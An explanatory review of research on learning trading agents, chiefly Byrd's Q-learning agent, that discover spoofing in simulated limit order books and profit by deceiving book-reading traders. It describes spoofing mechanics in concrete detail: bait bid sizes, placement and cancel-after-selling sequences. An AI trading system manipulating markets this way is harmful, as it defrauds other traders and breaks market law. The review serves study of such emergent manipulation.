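# Reinforcement-learning traders that discover spoofing and other order-book manipulation

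## Order books, spoofing and reinforcement learning

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders on an exchange intending to cancel them, so that other traders misread how much buying or selling interest there is. Usually a person plans it. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts. He had allegedly used an algorithm to place about $200 million of orders, then replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, 2021). Researchers have since been studying whether a trading program that learns by trial and error, and is instructed only to make money, could arrive at spoofing or something close to it without anyone planning it. Nearly all of that work uses simulated or mathematical markets.

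### The limit order book

Most financial and commodity exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Wang and colleagues give this small example:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 101.12 | 4 |
| Ask | 101.10 | 15 |
| Ask | 101.04 | 20 |
| Ask (best) | 101.03 | 8 |
| Bid (best) | 101.01 | 3 |
| Bid | 101.00 | 200 |
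| Bid | 100.99 | 11 |
| Bid | 100.98 | 18 |

A bid is an offer to buy and an ask is an offer to sell. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 0.02. The mid-price is the point halfway between them, here 101.02.

A limit order states a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. Orders at better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade oldest first. A market order trades at once at the best price available. A market order to buy ten shares would take the eight at 101.03 and two of the twenty at 101.04. The best ask would then be 101.04 and the mid-price would be half a cent higher, a rise known as the order's price impact.

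The 200-share bid at 101.00 stands out in the table, and in the model of Wang and colleagues it is the kind of order a spoofer places. Suppose the spoofer holds three shares and wants more than the 101.01 that a market order would fetch. The spoofer offers them at 101.03, behind the eight shares already offered at that price. Other traders see heavy demand, and some of them expect the price to rise and buy at 101.03. Once the three shares sell, the spoofer cancels the 200-share bid, having made 0.02 a share more than a market order would have. The risk is that a large seller arrives first. A market order to sell 50 shares would fill the three-share bid at 101.01 and then 47 shares of the spoofer's bid, leaving the spoofer with 47 unwanted shares.

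Whether a spoof order works depends on which part of the book other traders watch. A common summary of the book is volume imbalance, the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by their sum. In the table it is (3 − 8)/(3 + 8), or about −0.45. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, count anything below −1/3 as sell-heavy and anything above 1/3 as buy-heavy, so by their measure this book is sell-heavy despite the 200-share bid one cent below the best bid. Moving those 200 shares up to the best bid would raise the imbalance to 195/211, or about 0.92. To mislead traders who watch only the best prices, a spoofer therefore has to place the order at the best bid or ask, where it is most likely to trade.

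### Manipulation by quoting and by trading

US commodities law, as quoted in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the book. The European regulator ESMA uses one definition for both, which *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) reproduces. It covers placing multiple orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, while intending to trade on the other side.

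Quote stuffing usually means flooding a market with orders and cancellations to slow or confuse other traders, but usage varies. Byrd cites work that uses the term for a series of orders inside the spread that imitates a bidding war, and the US commodities regulator, the CFTC, lists overloading a quotation system among the reasons for spoofing. In pinging, a high-speed trader places orders inside the spread and cancels them almost instantly to find out whether there are large orders that the book does not display. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models pinging and treats it as controversial but not illegal.

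All of these work through quotes, meaning orders that sit in the book. Pump-and-dump works mainly through trades. The manipulator buys enough to push the price up, sometimes with the help of false rumours, and then sells at the higher price. The Oxford thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) distinguishes between quote-based manipulation, trade-based manipulation and information-based manipulation, which relies on misleading news. It classes spoofing as a special case of quote-based manipulation in which the trader would prefer the bait orders not to be filled.

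A program that learns from profit and loss can place deceptive orders at little cost unless someone fills them. But a pump-and-dump requires it to actually buy and sell, paying trading costs each time, and is profitable only if prices respond unevenly to the trades or other traders follow the move.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In Byrd's trading agent, the state is a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent holds stock, whether selling now would meet its profit target and whether it has unfilled orders. The agent has six actions: buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel all open orders, sell its holding, or do nothing. Its reward is the dollar gain or loss when it closes a position, minus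 a small penalty for every message to the exchange. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training improves that rule.

Byrd uses Q-learning, probably the most common method that needs no model of the market. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$: its current estimate of the reward that will follow, now and later, if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

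$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the largest entry in the table for that state. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves. In Byrd's experiments, it is one divided by the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, but never below 0.1.

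An example with invented figures shows what the rule does to an order that earns nothing by itself. The agent holds stock, cannot yet sell at its target, and has no open orders. For this state the table puts doing nothing at 20 and placing a buy order below the market at 10. The agent tries the buy order anyway, for the fifth time, so $\eta$ is 0.2. It pays a fee of 1. A moment later the price has risen and the profit target is within reach, a state whose best entry, for selling, is 100. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the new value of the buy order is

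$$10 + 0.2\,(-1 + 0.9 \times 100 - 10) = 25.8.$$

The agent's estimated value for placing the buy order is now higher than for doing nothing, so its policy has changed. No one told the agent that the order was bait, and the order itself brought in no money. Later attempts will lower the estimate if the price rose by luck. But if the price rose because other traders reacted to the order, the estimate will hold up, and the agent will keep placing buy orders even though it has no use for the purchases.

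The agent would never have learned this if it had always taken the action with the highest entry in the table, so RL methods include some exploration. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action in a fixed or shrinking share of cases. Another, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its entry.

Q-learning is one of several ways to find a policy. When there are too many states or trade sizes for a table, a neural network can replace the table, an approach called "deep" RL. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model a small market with known rules, so they calculate the best policy directly by value iteration instead of using trial and error. Cartea and colleagues also derive the best policy mathematically, and their results apply to any algorithm that finds it. Other researchers use evolutionary search, which breeds many complete strategies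 and keeps the most profitable. None of these methods includes a concept of manipulation unless the designer adds one.

### Why researchers build artificial markets

Backtesting, the usual way to test a trading program, replays recorded prices and calculates what the program would have earned. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, explains that a program cannot learn to manipulate this way because its orders don't change the recorded prices. Mizuta trained a program once with its trades affecting prices and once without, and it discovered manipulation only when they did. Backtesting may therefore accidentally protect a firm from training a program to manipulate, but the firm would lose that protection if the program kept learning from its own trades in a live market.

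An agent-based simulation supplies the missing reaction. It is an artificial market where many programmed traders send orders to a simulated exchange, and their trading sets the prices. In Wang and colleagues' model, some traders are zero-intelligence (ZI) traders, which bid around their own valuation and ignore the order book. Others are book-reading traders, which use recent orders to predict the prices at which orders will trade, so only they can be misled by a fake order.

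Researchers also have practical reasons to use simulators. Byrd notes that exchanges publish order data anonymously, so outsiders cannot link orders from the same trader, whereas a simulator records who sent each order. Researchers can also simulate the same market with and without a spoofer, or under a rule that no exchange has adopted. They have long used simulations to study regulation, and *A Brief Review of recent Artificial Market Simulation (Agent-Based Model, ABM) Studies* (Mizuta, 2016) surveys that work. Wang and colleagues argue that purely mathematical models must simplify markets severely to stay solvable, and that historical data alone are not enough to answer questions about changed rules.

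The same freedom is the method's main weakness, because whoever programs the other traders decides whether any of them can be fooled. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the ordinary traders settle on the strategies that earn the most against each other. Some of these traders still read the order book when a spoofer is present, though fewer than when there is none.

### Three degrees of discovery

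Studies in this field differ greatly in what the researcher supplied, even though their summaries often sound alike ("an agent spoofs a simulated market"). It helps to sort them by how much the researcher supplied.

In the first degree, researchers code the manipulation by hand. Wang and colleagues' spoofer, for example, keeps large buy orders one tick (the smallest price step) behind the best bid. Researchers can use such a study to measure what spoofing earns and whom it hurts, but not to find out whether a learning program would discover it.

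Studies of the second degree give the agent a menu on which some actions are already manipulative. The agent of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chooses among honest purchases and sales, their "manipulative" counterparts, and doing nothing. What it can reveal is when manipulation pays and how large a fine would make honest trading the better choice. That manipulation works at all is an assumption of the model, a point that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make against it in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*

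In the third degree, every action available to the agent is ordinary, and the manipulation lies in the sequence. Byrd illustrates this with eight messages: one market purchase, three limit orders to buy below the best bid, one market sale and three cancellations. If a trader buys, places the three limit orders, sells and then cancels all three, the sequence looks like spoofing. It does not if the trader places one limit order and cancels it, sells, places the other two, buys and then cancels both. Banning particular actions would do little to stop such an agent, because honest traders routinely send each of these messages. Supporting the worry about unplanned manipulation requires evidence of the third degree.

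The boundary is less clear than the labels suggest, because a designer can give an agent actions that are easy to combine into a spoof. Byrd's agent can cancel a waiting buy order and place it again near the current price, which is how a spoofer keeps bait near the market. The agent of Cartea and colleagues can place a large limit order that it cancels before its next move. Both actions have honest uses and neither is labelled as spoofing, but they make spoofing easier for an agent to find. Mizuta's program had the simplest set of actions: buy one share, sell one share, or do nothing.

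### The research from 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Martínez-Miranda and colleagues work out when a trader should choose spoofing or pinging from a labelled menu.
- **2017:** Wang and Wellman, in a first paper titled *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, put a hand-coded spoofer into an agent-based market.
- **2019:** Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, program traders to distort a benchmark, a reference price on which other contracts depend.
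- **2020:** Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) derive the best use of spoof orders for an investor who risks a fine, and Mizuta's evolved program discovers a pump-and-dump.
- **2021:** Wang and colleagues extend the 2017 model and test defences against spoofing.
- **2022:** Byrd's Q-learning agent arrives at spoofing from ordinary actions, while Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, let deep RL generate the manipulative strategies.
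- **2023:** Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, derive conditions under which a learning market maker will spoof, and find that Nasdaq data meet them.
- **2024:** Gu and colleagues (2024) vary the liquidity of a simulated market to see how it changes the effect of spoofing.
- **2025:** *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) adds a language model to a learning trader, and García Arenas extends the market-maker analysis.
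- **2026:** Tsaknaki and colleagues train a deep RL agent that profits from its own price impact, and Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, evolve one that repeatedly buys, pushes the price up and sells.

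## Why fake orders change what other traders do

A spoof order makes money only if other traders see it and trade differently, whether a person or a learning program placed it. Nasdaq records show that traders do behave differently when one side of the order book is much larger than the other. But most of the orders in those records are presumably genuine, so they aren't enough to show whether a fake order has the same effect.

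### How traders respond to a lopsided book

With $V^b$ shares at the best bid and $V^a$ at the best ask, volume imbalance is

$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}.$$

Cartea and colleagues classify the book as buy-heavy when its imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. This means the best bid holds more than twice as many shares as the best ask in a buy-heavy book, and less than half as many in a sell-heavy one. If each side holds 1,000 shares, the imbalance is 0. A new bid for 3,000 shares at the best bid price raises it to (4,000 − 1,000)/(4,000 + 1,000), or 0.6. Any new bid at that price for more than 1,000 shares would have made the book buy-heavy.

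Traders have good reason to watch volume imbalance. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang examined Nasdaq trading in October 2017. While Intel's book was buy-heavy, its mid-price rose 0.112 times a second and fell 0.048 times a second, so 70% of the moves were upward. A buyer who expects a rise has less reason to wait with a limit order and may send a market order before the price goes up. According to García Arenas, traders form such expectations because they take a large order on one side, with nothing matching it on the other, as a sign of good or bad news about the asset. Cartea and colleagues also cite a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that trading algorithms use 100 to 1,000 inputs and that volume imbalance is one of the key ones.

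Their own data cover six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. Each cell below gives the figure for a neutral book, then for a buy-heavy one. The third column of figures is the product of the first two.

| Stock | Buy market orders per second | Average size (shares) | Shares bought per second | Chance that a sell order at the best ask fills within a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.176 → 0.525 | 111 → 62 | 19.6 → 32.7 | 12.9% → 19.1% |
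| Amazon | 0.168 → 0.447 | 109 → 62 | 18.2 → 27.6 | 12.3% → 19.0% |
| Cisco | 0.025 → 0.101 | 182 → 110 | 4.6 → 11.1 | 1.5% → 3.8% |
| Intel | 0.042 → 0.138 | 257 → 144 | 10.8 → 19.8 | 2.2% → 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 0.350 → 0.461 | 46 → 21 | 16.2 → 9.5 | 21.4% → 25.3% |
| Tesla | 0.677 → 0.773 | 56 → 27 | 38.1 → 20.5 | 27.5% → 32.2% |

For Apple, buy orders arrive three times as often in a buy-heavy book, but they are smaller, so the volume bought rises by only about two thirds. Cartea and colleagues conclude that buying is generally heavier in a buy-heavy book. Multiplying order frequency by order size supports this conclusion for four of the six stocks but gives the opposite result for Microsoft and Tesla. The figures in the last column matter more to a spoofer, who wants a genuine sell order to fill quickly, and they rise for all six stocks.

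The pattern doesn't hold for every stock or period. In the 2017 data, buy market orders for Amazon, Baidu and Google arrived more often when the book was sell-heavy than when it was buy-heavy. Google's mid-price rose about as often as it fell in a buy-heavy book (0.508 against 0.489 times a second), so buyers had little reason to react to one. By April 2023, Amazon showed the usual pattern. The reaction a program learned to exploit in one stock might be absent in another, or in the same stock a few years later.

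### Would a fake imbalance work as well?

Suppose good news about a company leads some buyers to place limit orders at the best bid and others to buy immediately with market orders. The news causes both the buy-heavy book and the faster arrival of market orders. A fake bid would make the book buy-heavy without the news, and perhaps without the extra buying.

In the 2017 data, Apple's best ask also held fewer shares when the book was buy-heavy, averaging 189 compared with 438 when it was neutral. A sell order that joins a genuinely buy-heavy book therefore has fewer shares ahead of it, and may fill sooner for that reason alone. A fake bid adds to the queue of buyers without shortening the queue of sellers, so the fill probabilities in the table probably overstate what a spoofer would gain.

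Nobody can tell a fake bid from a genuine one when it arrives. An algorithm that takes volume imbalance as an input will respond to both, at least until its owner learns to discount large orders that keep disappearing. The mathematical models rely on this response. Cartea and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that other traders believe the lopsided book is genuine. In the main version of their 2023 model, from which they derive conditions for a market maker to spoof, they assume that a large order always tilts the book.

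Fake orders also have to be large to be convincing. The 2020 paper estimates that a spoofer needed bids for about 10,154 shares, roughly thirty times the size of an average limit order, to turn Intel's book from sell-heavy to buy-heavy in October 2017. For a book that starts out neutral, the two-to-one rule gives about 3,250 shares for Intel and 440 for Apple.

### A market where only some traders read the book

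Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a fake order directly by running their artificial market with and without it. The market has a single security, whose underlying value starts at its long-run average of 100,000. At each of 10,000 time steps, the value moves 5% of the way back towards that average and receives a random shock. There are 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each of whom arrives about once every 200 steps. On arrival, a trader sees the underlying value with some error and places an order to buy or sell one unit. Traders also differ in how much they want to hold, which gives them a reason to trade with each other.

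Each zero-intelligence trader picks a profit at random and sets its price to earn it, but may accept the best price on offer if that would earn a large enough share of the profit.

The book-reading traders use a method called heuristic belief learning (HBL). A buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price $P$ will trade as

$$f(P) = \frac{T(P) + A(P)}{T(P) + A(P) + R(P)}.$$

$T(P)$ is the number of recent bids at $P$ or lower that traded, and $A(P)$ is the number of recent offers to sell at $P$ or lower. Both suggest that a bid at $P$ would succeed. $R(P)$ is the number of recent bids at $P$ or higher that failed, which suggests that it would fail. A bid still waiting in the book counts as a partial failure, and after 200 steps as a complete one. A buyer who values a unit at $v$ bids the price that maximizes $(v - P)\,f(P)$. Sellers use the mirror image of this rule.

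The spoofer's bait is a bid for 200 units that stays one tick behind the best bid. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* that this works because book-readers treat the unfilled 200 units as failed bids. For example, a buyer might value a unit at 110 (the remaining figures are invented). At a price of 100, it remembers seven orders that suggest success and three failures, so its estimated chance of success, $f(100)$, is 0.7 and its expected gain is 10 × 0.7 = 7. At 102, it remembers eight and two, for an expected gain of 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, so it bids 100. Now a spoofer places 200 units at 100. After only 20 steps, they count as 20 failures, which lowers $f(100)$ to 7/30 and the expected gain at 100 to 2.3. The expected gain at 102 is still 6.4, so the buyer bids 102.

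Wang and colleagues describe the misled traders as believing that the security is worth more. In their formulas, though, a trader's valuation depends only on its own observations and preferences. The fake order changes the estimated chance that a low bid will trade. It doesn't change volume imbalance, because it sits behind the best bid. The simulation therefore tests a different reaction from the one in the Nasdaq data, though a spoofer could exploit either.

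### What the programmed spoofer does to the market

The researchers used empirical game-theoretic analysis to find which strategies the ordinary traders would settle on. Traders could choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies and four book-reading ones, which look back over the last two, three, five or eight trades. The researchers simulated many combinations thousands of times each, recorded what every strategy earned, and searched for an equilibrium, a mix of strategies in which no trader would earn more by switching to another of the eleven. To keep the search manageable, they approximated the 28-trader market with a four-player game and the 65-trader market with a five-player game. They repeated the search in nine environments, which combined small, medium or large shocks to the underlying value with small, medium or large errors in traders' observations of it.

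Without a spoofer, book-reading appeared in equilibrium in 16 of the 18 combinations of environment and market size. The two exceptions were small markets with large shocks and small or medium observation errors. Large shocks make past orders a poor guide to future prices, while small or medium errors leave traders' own observations useful. Markets with book-readers generally had larger total gains from trade and prices closer to the underlying value.

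The researchers then added the spoofer while everyone else kept the same strategy, and ran 20,000 matched pairs of simulations for each equilibrium that included book-readers. Traders arrived at the same moments and saw the same values in both halves of a pair, so any difference came from the fake order. Prices rose in every environment, and rose more in the smaller market. The effect tended to grow where book-readers were the majority, because each misled bid became evidence for the next book-reader. Where they were not the majority, zero-intelligence traders partly corrected the price. In the first version of the study, Wang and colleagues also reported that spoofing left prices significantly further from the underlying value.

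In the 28-trader market, book-readers together lost an average of 184 units of surplus (their gains from trade), while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. In the 65-trader market, book-readers lost 238 and zero-intelligence traders gained 40. The spoofer did not trade in these runs, so it did not gain the difference. The net loss, about 1% of all gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger, must come from traded units going to traders who valued them less.

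To measure what spoofing earns, the researchers had the spoofer buy one unit below the long-run average value, either spoof or wait for 1,000 steps, and then sell above that average. Spoofing raised its mean profit from 201.8 to 206.1 (2%) in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 (9%) in the larger. The increase was statistically significant in every environment, but nearly all of the profit came from buying low and waiting to sell.

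That is a small reward, especially for a spoofer with unusual advantages. It reacts instantly, so its fake orders never trade, and it places 200 units when one side of the book normally holds 12 or 30. A better strategy can earn more. Gu and colleagues built a related market in which the spoofer places a real sell order alongside each fake bid. When it offered to sell just one tick above the estimated value, the low offer reduced book-readers' expectations and cancelled the effect of the fake bid. Better selling prices ranged from 10 ticks above that value in the most liquid market to 140 in the least liquid. Spoofers using them earned much more where liquidity was low, and book-readers there lost heavily. One of these spoofers used reinforcement learning, but only to choose the selling price, since the researchers had built in the fake bid.

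### Why book-reading survives

When Wang and colleagues searched for new equilibria with the spoofer present, some traders still read the order book in 14 of the 18 cases, even though doing so can lose them money. The spoofer therefore still had traders to mislead in those cases. The table shows four environments from the 65-trader market, with a range where the search found several equilibria.

| Shocks to value | Errors in what traders see | Book-readers, no spoofer | Book-readers, spoofer | Total surplus, no spoofer | Total surplus, spoofer |
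|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
| Large | Large | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

The order book reflects information from dozens of other traders, and one dishonest order distorts only part of it. A trader with a poor estimate of the value has little else to rely on, which is probably why most traders keep reading the book in the last row. In the third row, the book was less useful to begin with, and spoofing was enough to make every trader stop reading it. That row also has the largest fall in surplus, about 5%. In this model, spoofing does the most damage when it makes traders stop reading the book, but the spoofer can then no longer profit from misleading them.

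Adding a twelfth strategy could upset any of these equilibria. When the researchers later let traders who read the order book ignore orders at chosen price levels, spoofing no longer significantly reduced traders' surplus. The basic result is still plausible: a spoofer can keep profiting by taking a little from traders who still gain more from reading the book than they lose to spoofing.

### Spoofing by people in Korea and Taiwan

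Studies of human spoofers provide evidence from real markets, where researchers did not program how other traders respond. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used data on every order and trade on the Korea Exchange during their study period, including the account behind each one. According to the summary by Cartea and colleagues, they counted an order as spoofing if it was at least six ticks from the market price and at least twice the average size of the previous day's orders. Such orders seldom traded, but under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time, they created the impression of a large imbalance. The accounts that placed them made substantial extra profits. About half of the orders accompanied day trading. The spoofers favoured volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with less transparent management.

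*Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors*, by a different Wang (2019), found that both institutions and individuals spoofed in Taiwan's index futures market, and that it was profitable. Prices rose after fake buy orders and fell after fake sell orders, a reaction for which the Nasdaq data gave only suggestive evidence. Trading volume, the spread and volatility all increased afterwards.

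Neither study has the simulator's matched pairs, and spoofers choose when to place fake orders. In Taiwan they were more likely to place fake buy orders when the price was low, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. In both studies, intent also had to be inferred from the pattern of orders. The strongest evidence that visibility matters comes from Korea, where the number of spoofing orders fell drastically after the exchange changed what it disclosed about the order book.

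## A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

Wang and colleagues hand-coded the spoofer in their simulations. Byrd also started with a hand-coded spoofer in a simulated stock market, but then replaced it with a Q-learning agent whose only goal was trading profit. The agent learned to trade much like the hand-coded spoofer, and it earned more at four of the six order sizes Byrd tried. This is the most direct evidence so far that an agent can learn to spoof starting from ordinary actions, but the result depends heavily on how Byrd built the market and the agent.

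### The traders it faced

Apart from the agent, the market has 1,010 programmed traders, including 500 zero-intelligence traders and 500 value traders. The value traders estimate what the stock is worth, buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above.

The other ten are order-book-imbalance (OBI) traders, which try to predict short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd's paper doesn't give their exact rule, but Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, describe one for the same kind of trader. It calculates the buy side's share of the volume in the book:

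$$I = \frac{\text{shares bid}}{\text{shares bid} + \text{shares offered}}$$

In the 2020 experiments, the trader buys when $I$ rises above 0.67 and sells when it falls below 0.33. It closes its position when $I$ moves back by 0.085 from its most favourable level. When $I$ is 0.67, there are about two shares in buy orders for every share in sell orders, almost the same ratio that Cartea and colleagues use to define a buy-heavy book.

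But Cartea and colleagues count only the best bid and ask, whereas these traders count ten price levels on each side, all with equal weight. A bid several ticks below the best price therefore affects them as much as one at the best price but is much less likely to be filled. If Byrd kept these settings in 2022, the agent could mislead these traders with spoof orders that had little risk of being filled.

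### What the agent could see and do

The agent's state consists of up to seven true-or-false conditions. Three concern its holdings, its profit target and its open orders. The other four are whether it bought its stock at a good price, whether it could now buy below a price it treats as reasonable, whether selling now would exceed its loss limit, and whether the market has moved since it placed its open orders.

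Seven such facts allow at most 128 states, so with six actions the agent has at most 768 values to learn. None of the facts describes the other traders or the volume in the book, so the agent has no information about why its bids might matter. It can learn only that its profit target tends to become reachable after it posts a bid.

The agent can hold only a set quantity of stock and cannot bet on a fall in price. Its reward is its trading profit minus message costs. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated trading days, tested it for ten more, and repeated this ten times with different random conditions.

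Before any training, Byrd checked that these states and actions made spoofing possible by writing a spoofing policy by hand:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| No stock, no open orders, and the price is good | Buy at once |
| Holds stock, no open orders, and neither the profit target nor the loss limit is reached | Place a bid slightly below the market |
| Holds stock, neither limit is reached, and the market has moved since the bid | Cancel the bid and place a new one near the current price |
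| Holds stock, and the profit target or loss limit is reached | Sell |
| No stock, but bids are still open | Cancel them |
| Anything else | Do nothing |

### One cycle of buying, baiting and selling

Byrd did not publish the agent's learned policy, so the hand-written policy is the best guide to what a cycle looks like. The volumes in this example are invented, and the OBI traders follow the 2020 rule.

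Suppose the top ten levels hold 1,000 shares on each side, so $I$ is 0.5. The agent buys its stock and then posts a bid for 1,500 shares a little below the best bid. $I$ rises to 2,500/3,500, or 0.71, and the OBI traders start buying, which pushes the price up. If the price moves away from the agent's bid, the agent cancels it and reposts it closer to the market to keep the book lopsided. Once the profit target is within reach, the agent sells its stock and then cancels the 1,500-share bid.

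The cancellation may also help the agent start the next cycle. It brings $I$ back to around 0.5, a much larger drop than 0.085, so the OBI traders sell to close their positions. Their selling pushes the price down, which may let the agent buy cheaply again. Byrd doesn't describe this last step, but it follows from the 2020 rule.

A smaller bid might have no effect. In the example, a bid for 750 shares would raise $I$ only to 0.64, which is too low for the OBI traders to react.

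### What it earned, and who paid

Byrd first trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made an average of $405 a day and lost money on 5% of days. An honest policy that Byrd wrote by hand earned $517 a day. Byrd then trained an unrestricted agent, which had all six actions, with six different bid sizes. The table shows average daily profit in thousands of dollars.

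| Size of bid (shares) | Learning agent | Each slower OBI trader | Fastest OBI trader | Each value trader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bids (restricted agent) | 0.41 | −1.78 | 2.12 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 750 | 23.6 | −118.6 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.5 | −293.5 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,250 | 119.5 | −499.6 | −73.3 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| 1,500 | 121.0 | −546.7 | −101.0 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
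| 2,000 | 96.2 | −614.3 | −143.3 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| 2,500 | 61.8 | −756.6 | −214.7 | 3.4 | 10.5 |

The unrestricted agent earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, or 58 to 299 times as much as the restricted one. Its profit was more than four times as high with 1,000-share bids as with 750-share bids, perhaps because the smaller bids often failed to trigger the OBI traders. With 750-share bids, the fastest OBI trader made more than the agent, possibly by buying ahead of the nine slower ones.

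Multiplying each figure by the number of traders of that kind gives totals that cancel out almost exactly, so they show where the money went. With 1,000-share bids, the nine slower OBI traders together lost about $2.64 million a day. Of that, the zero-intelligence traders gained $1.91 million, the value traders $0.61 million, and the agent less than 4%.

These ordinary traders seem to have gained because the misled OBI traders bought at high prices and sold at low ones, usually with ordinary traders on the other side. Byrd suggests instead that the OBI traders had been exploiting ordinary traders and no longer could. The first row of the table makes this unlikely, because the ten OBI traders together were already losing about $13,900 a day when the agent could not post bids.

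The agent's profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm it causes. As its bids grew from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, its profit halved while the OBI traders' losses kept rising. The agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accidentally filled its bids. Larger bids would make these accidents more expensive.

### What the spoofing detector measures

Byrd's evidence that the agent was spoofing comes mainly from a detector, a neural network that scores any run of 20 order messages from 0 to 1. To train it, Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, most of them with the hand-coded spoofer, and cut every trader's messages into runs of 20. This produced about 2.6 million examples, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. Byrd labelled all of the spoofer's runs as spoofing, except on days when it traded in an honest mode, and everything else as not spoofing.

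The final detector uses only whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. In a test on about 520,000 examples not used in training, it missed one run of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

The hand-written spoofing policy scored 0.842 on average, and the honest one scored 0.000. The unrestricted learning agent averaged 0.755 across all bid sizes, fairly close to the spoofing policy. The restricted agent scored almost exactly zero, but this adds little evidence because it could not post a waiting bid or cancel one.

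The detector's accuracy is less informative than it appears. The detector could identify nearly all of the spoofing from order placements and cancellations alone, which suggests that no one else in this market cancelled orders in a similar pattern. The market has no market makers, traders that continuously offer to both buy and sell and often cancel orders as prices move. A detector that ignores price and size might flag some of them too. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score and that the result depends on the detector's quality.

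The OBI traders' losses are separate evidence. Each of the slower ones lost at least 67 times as much when the agent could post bids as when it could not, so the bids changed how they traded. But a large, honest bid could mislead them too, so the case for spoofing also depends on the agent's messages, which resembled those of a trader that buys, posts bids, sells and cancels.

### How much of the result holds up

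The most serious objection is that Byrd made spoofing easy to find. The hand-written spoofing policy uses all six of the agent's actions and six of its seven facts. One action cancels a bid and reposts it near the market in a single step, and one fact indicates when that would be useful. With at most 768 values to learn, random exploration could find the sequence quickly. An agent that had to choose its own prices and sizes from a raw order book would find spoofing much harder to discover. Still, Byrd did not reward the agent for posting bids or tell it to sell before cancelling them, so it had to learn the order of those steps from profit alone.

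A second weakness is the comparison between the two agents. The restricted agent can neither cancel orders nor place waiting bids, so some of the other agent's extra profit could come from using waiting bids honestly, to buy at lower prices. Agents that Byrd later trained to avoid high detector scores still made around $20,000 a day, so a large profit in this market does not by itself prove spoofing. Byrd could have tested the spoofing explanation more directly by training the agent in a market without OBI traders, or by reporting how often its bids traded. Mizuta made this kind of comparison by training with and without price impact.

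The OBI traders also keep trading the same way despite losses that would make real firms change their strategy or stop. With 2,500-share bids, each slower one loses about $757,000 a day. Most of them lost money even without a spoofer. In the 2020 experiments by Byrd and colleagues, the fastest of ten OBI traders made an average of $2,681 a day, while the second fastest lost $3,297 and the slowest lost $24,474. When Wang and colleagues let traders choose their strategies, spoofing added less than a tenth to the spoofer's profit. The two studies differ in other ways, including how often the spoofer can trade, but the dollar amounts in Byrd's table clearly don't show what spoofing would earn against traders who adapt.

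The agent also has a large speed advantage. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the OBI traders' messages take 21 to 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long. The agent can usually withdraw a bid before anyone reacts to a change in the market. It also faces no fines, and no exchange or broker cuts off its access.

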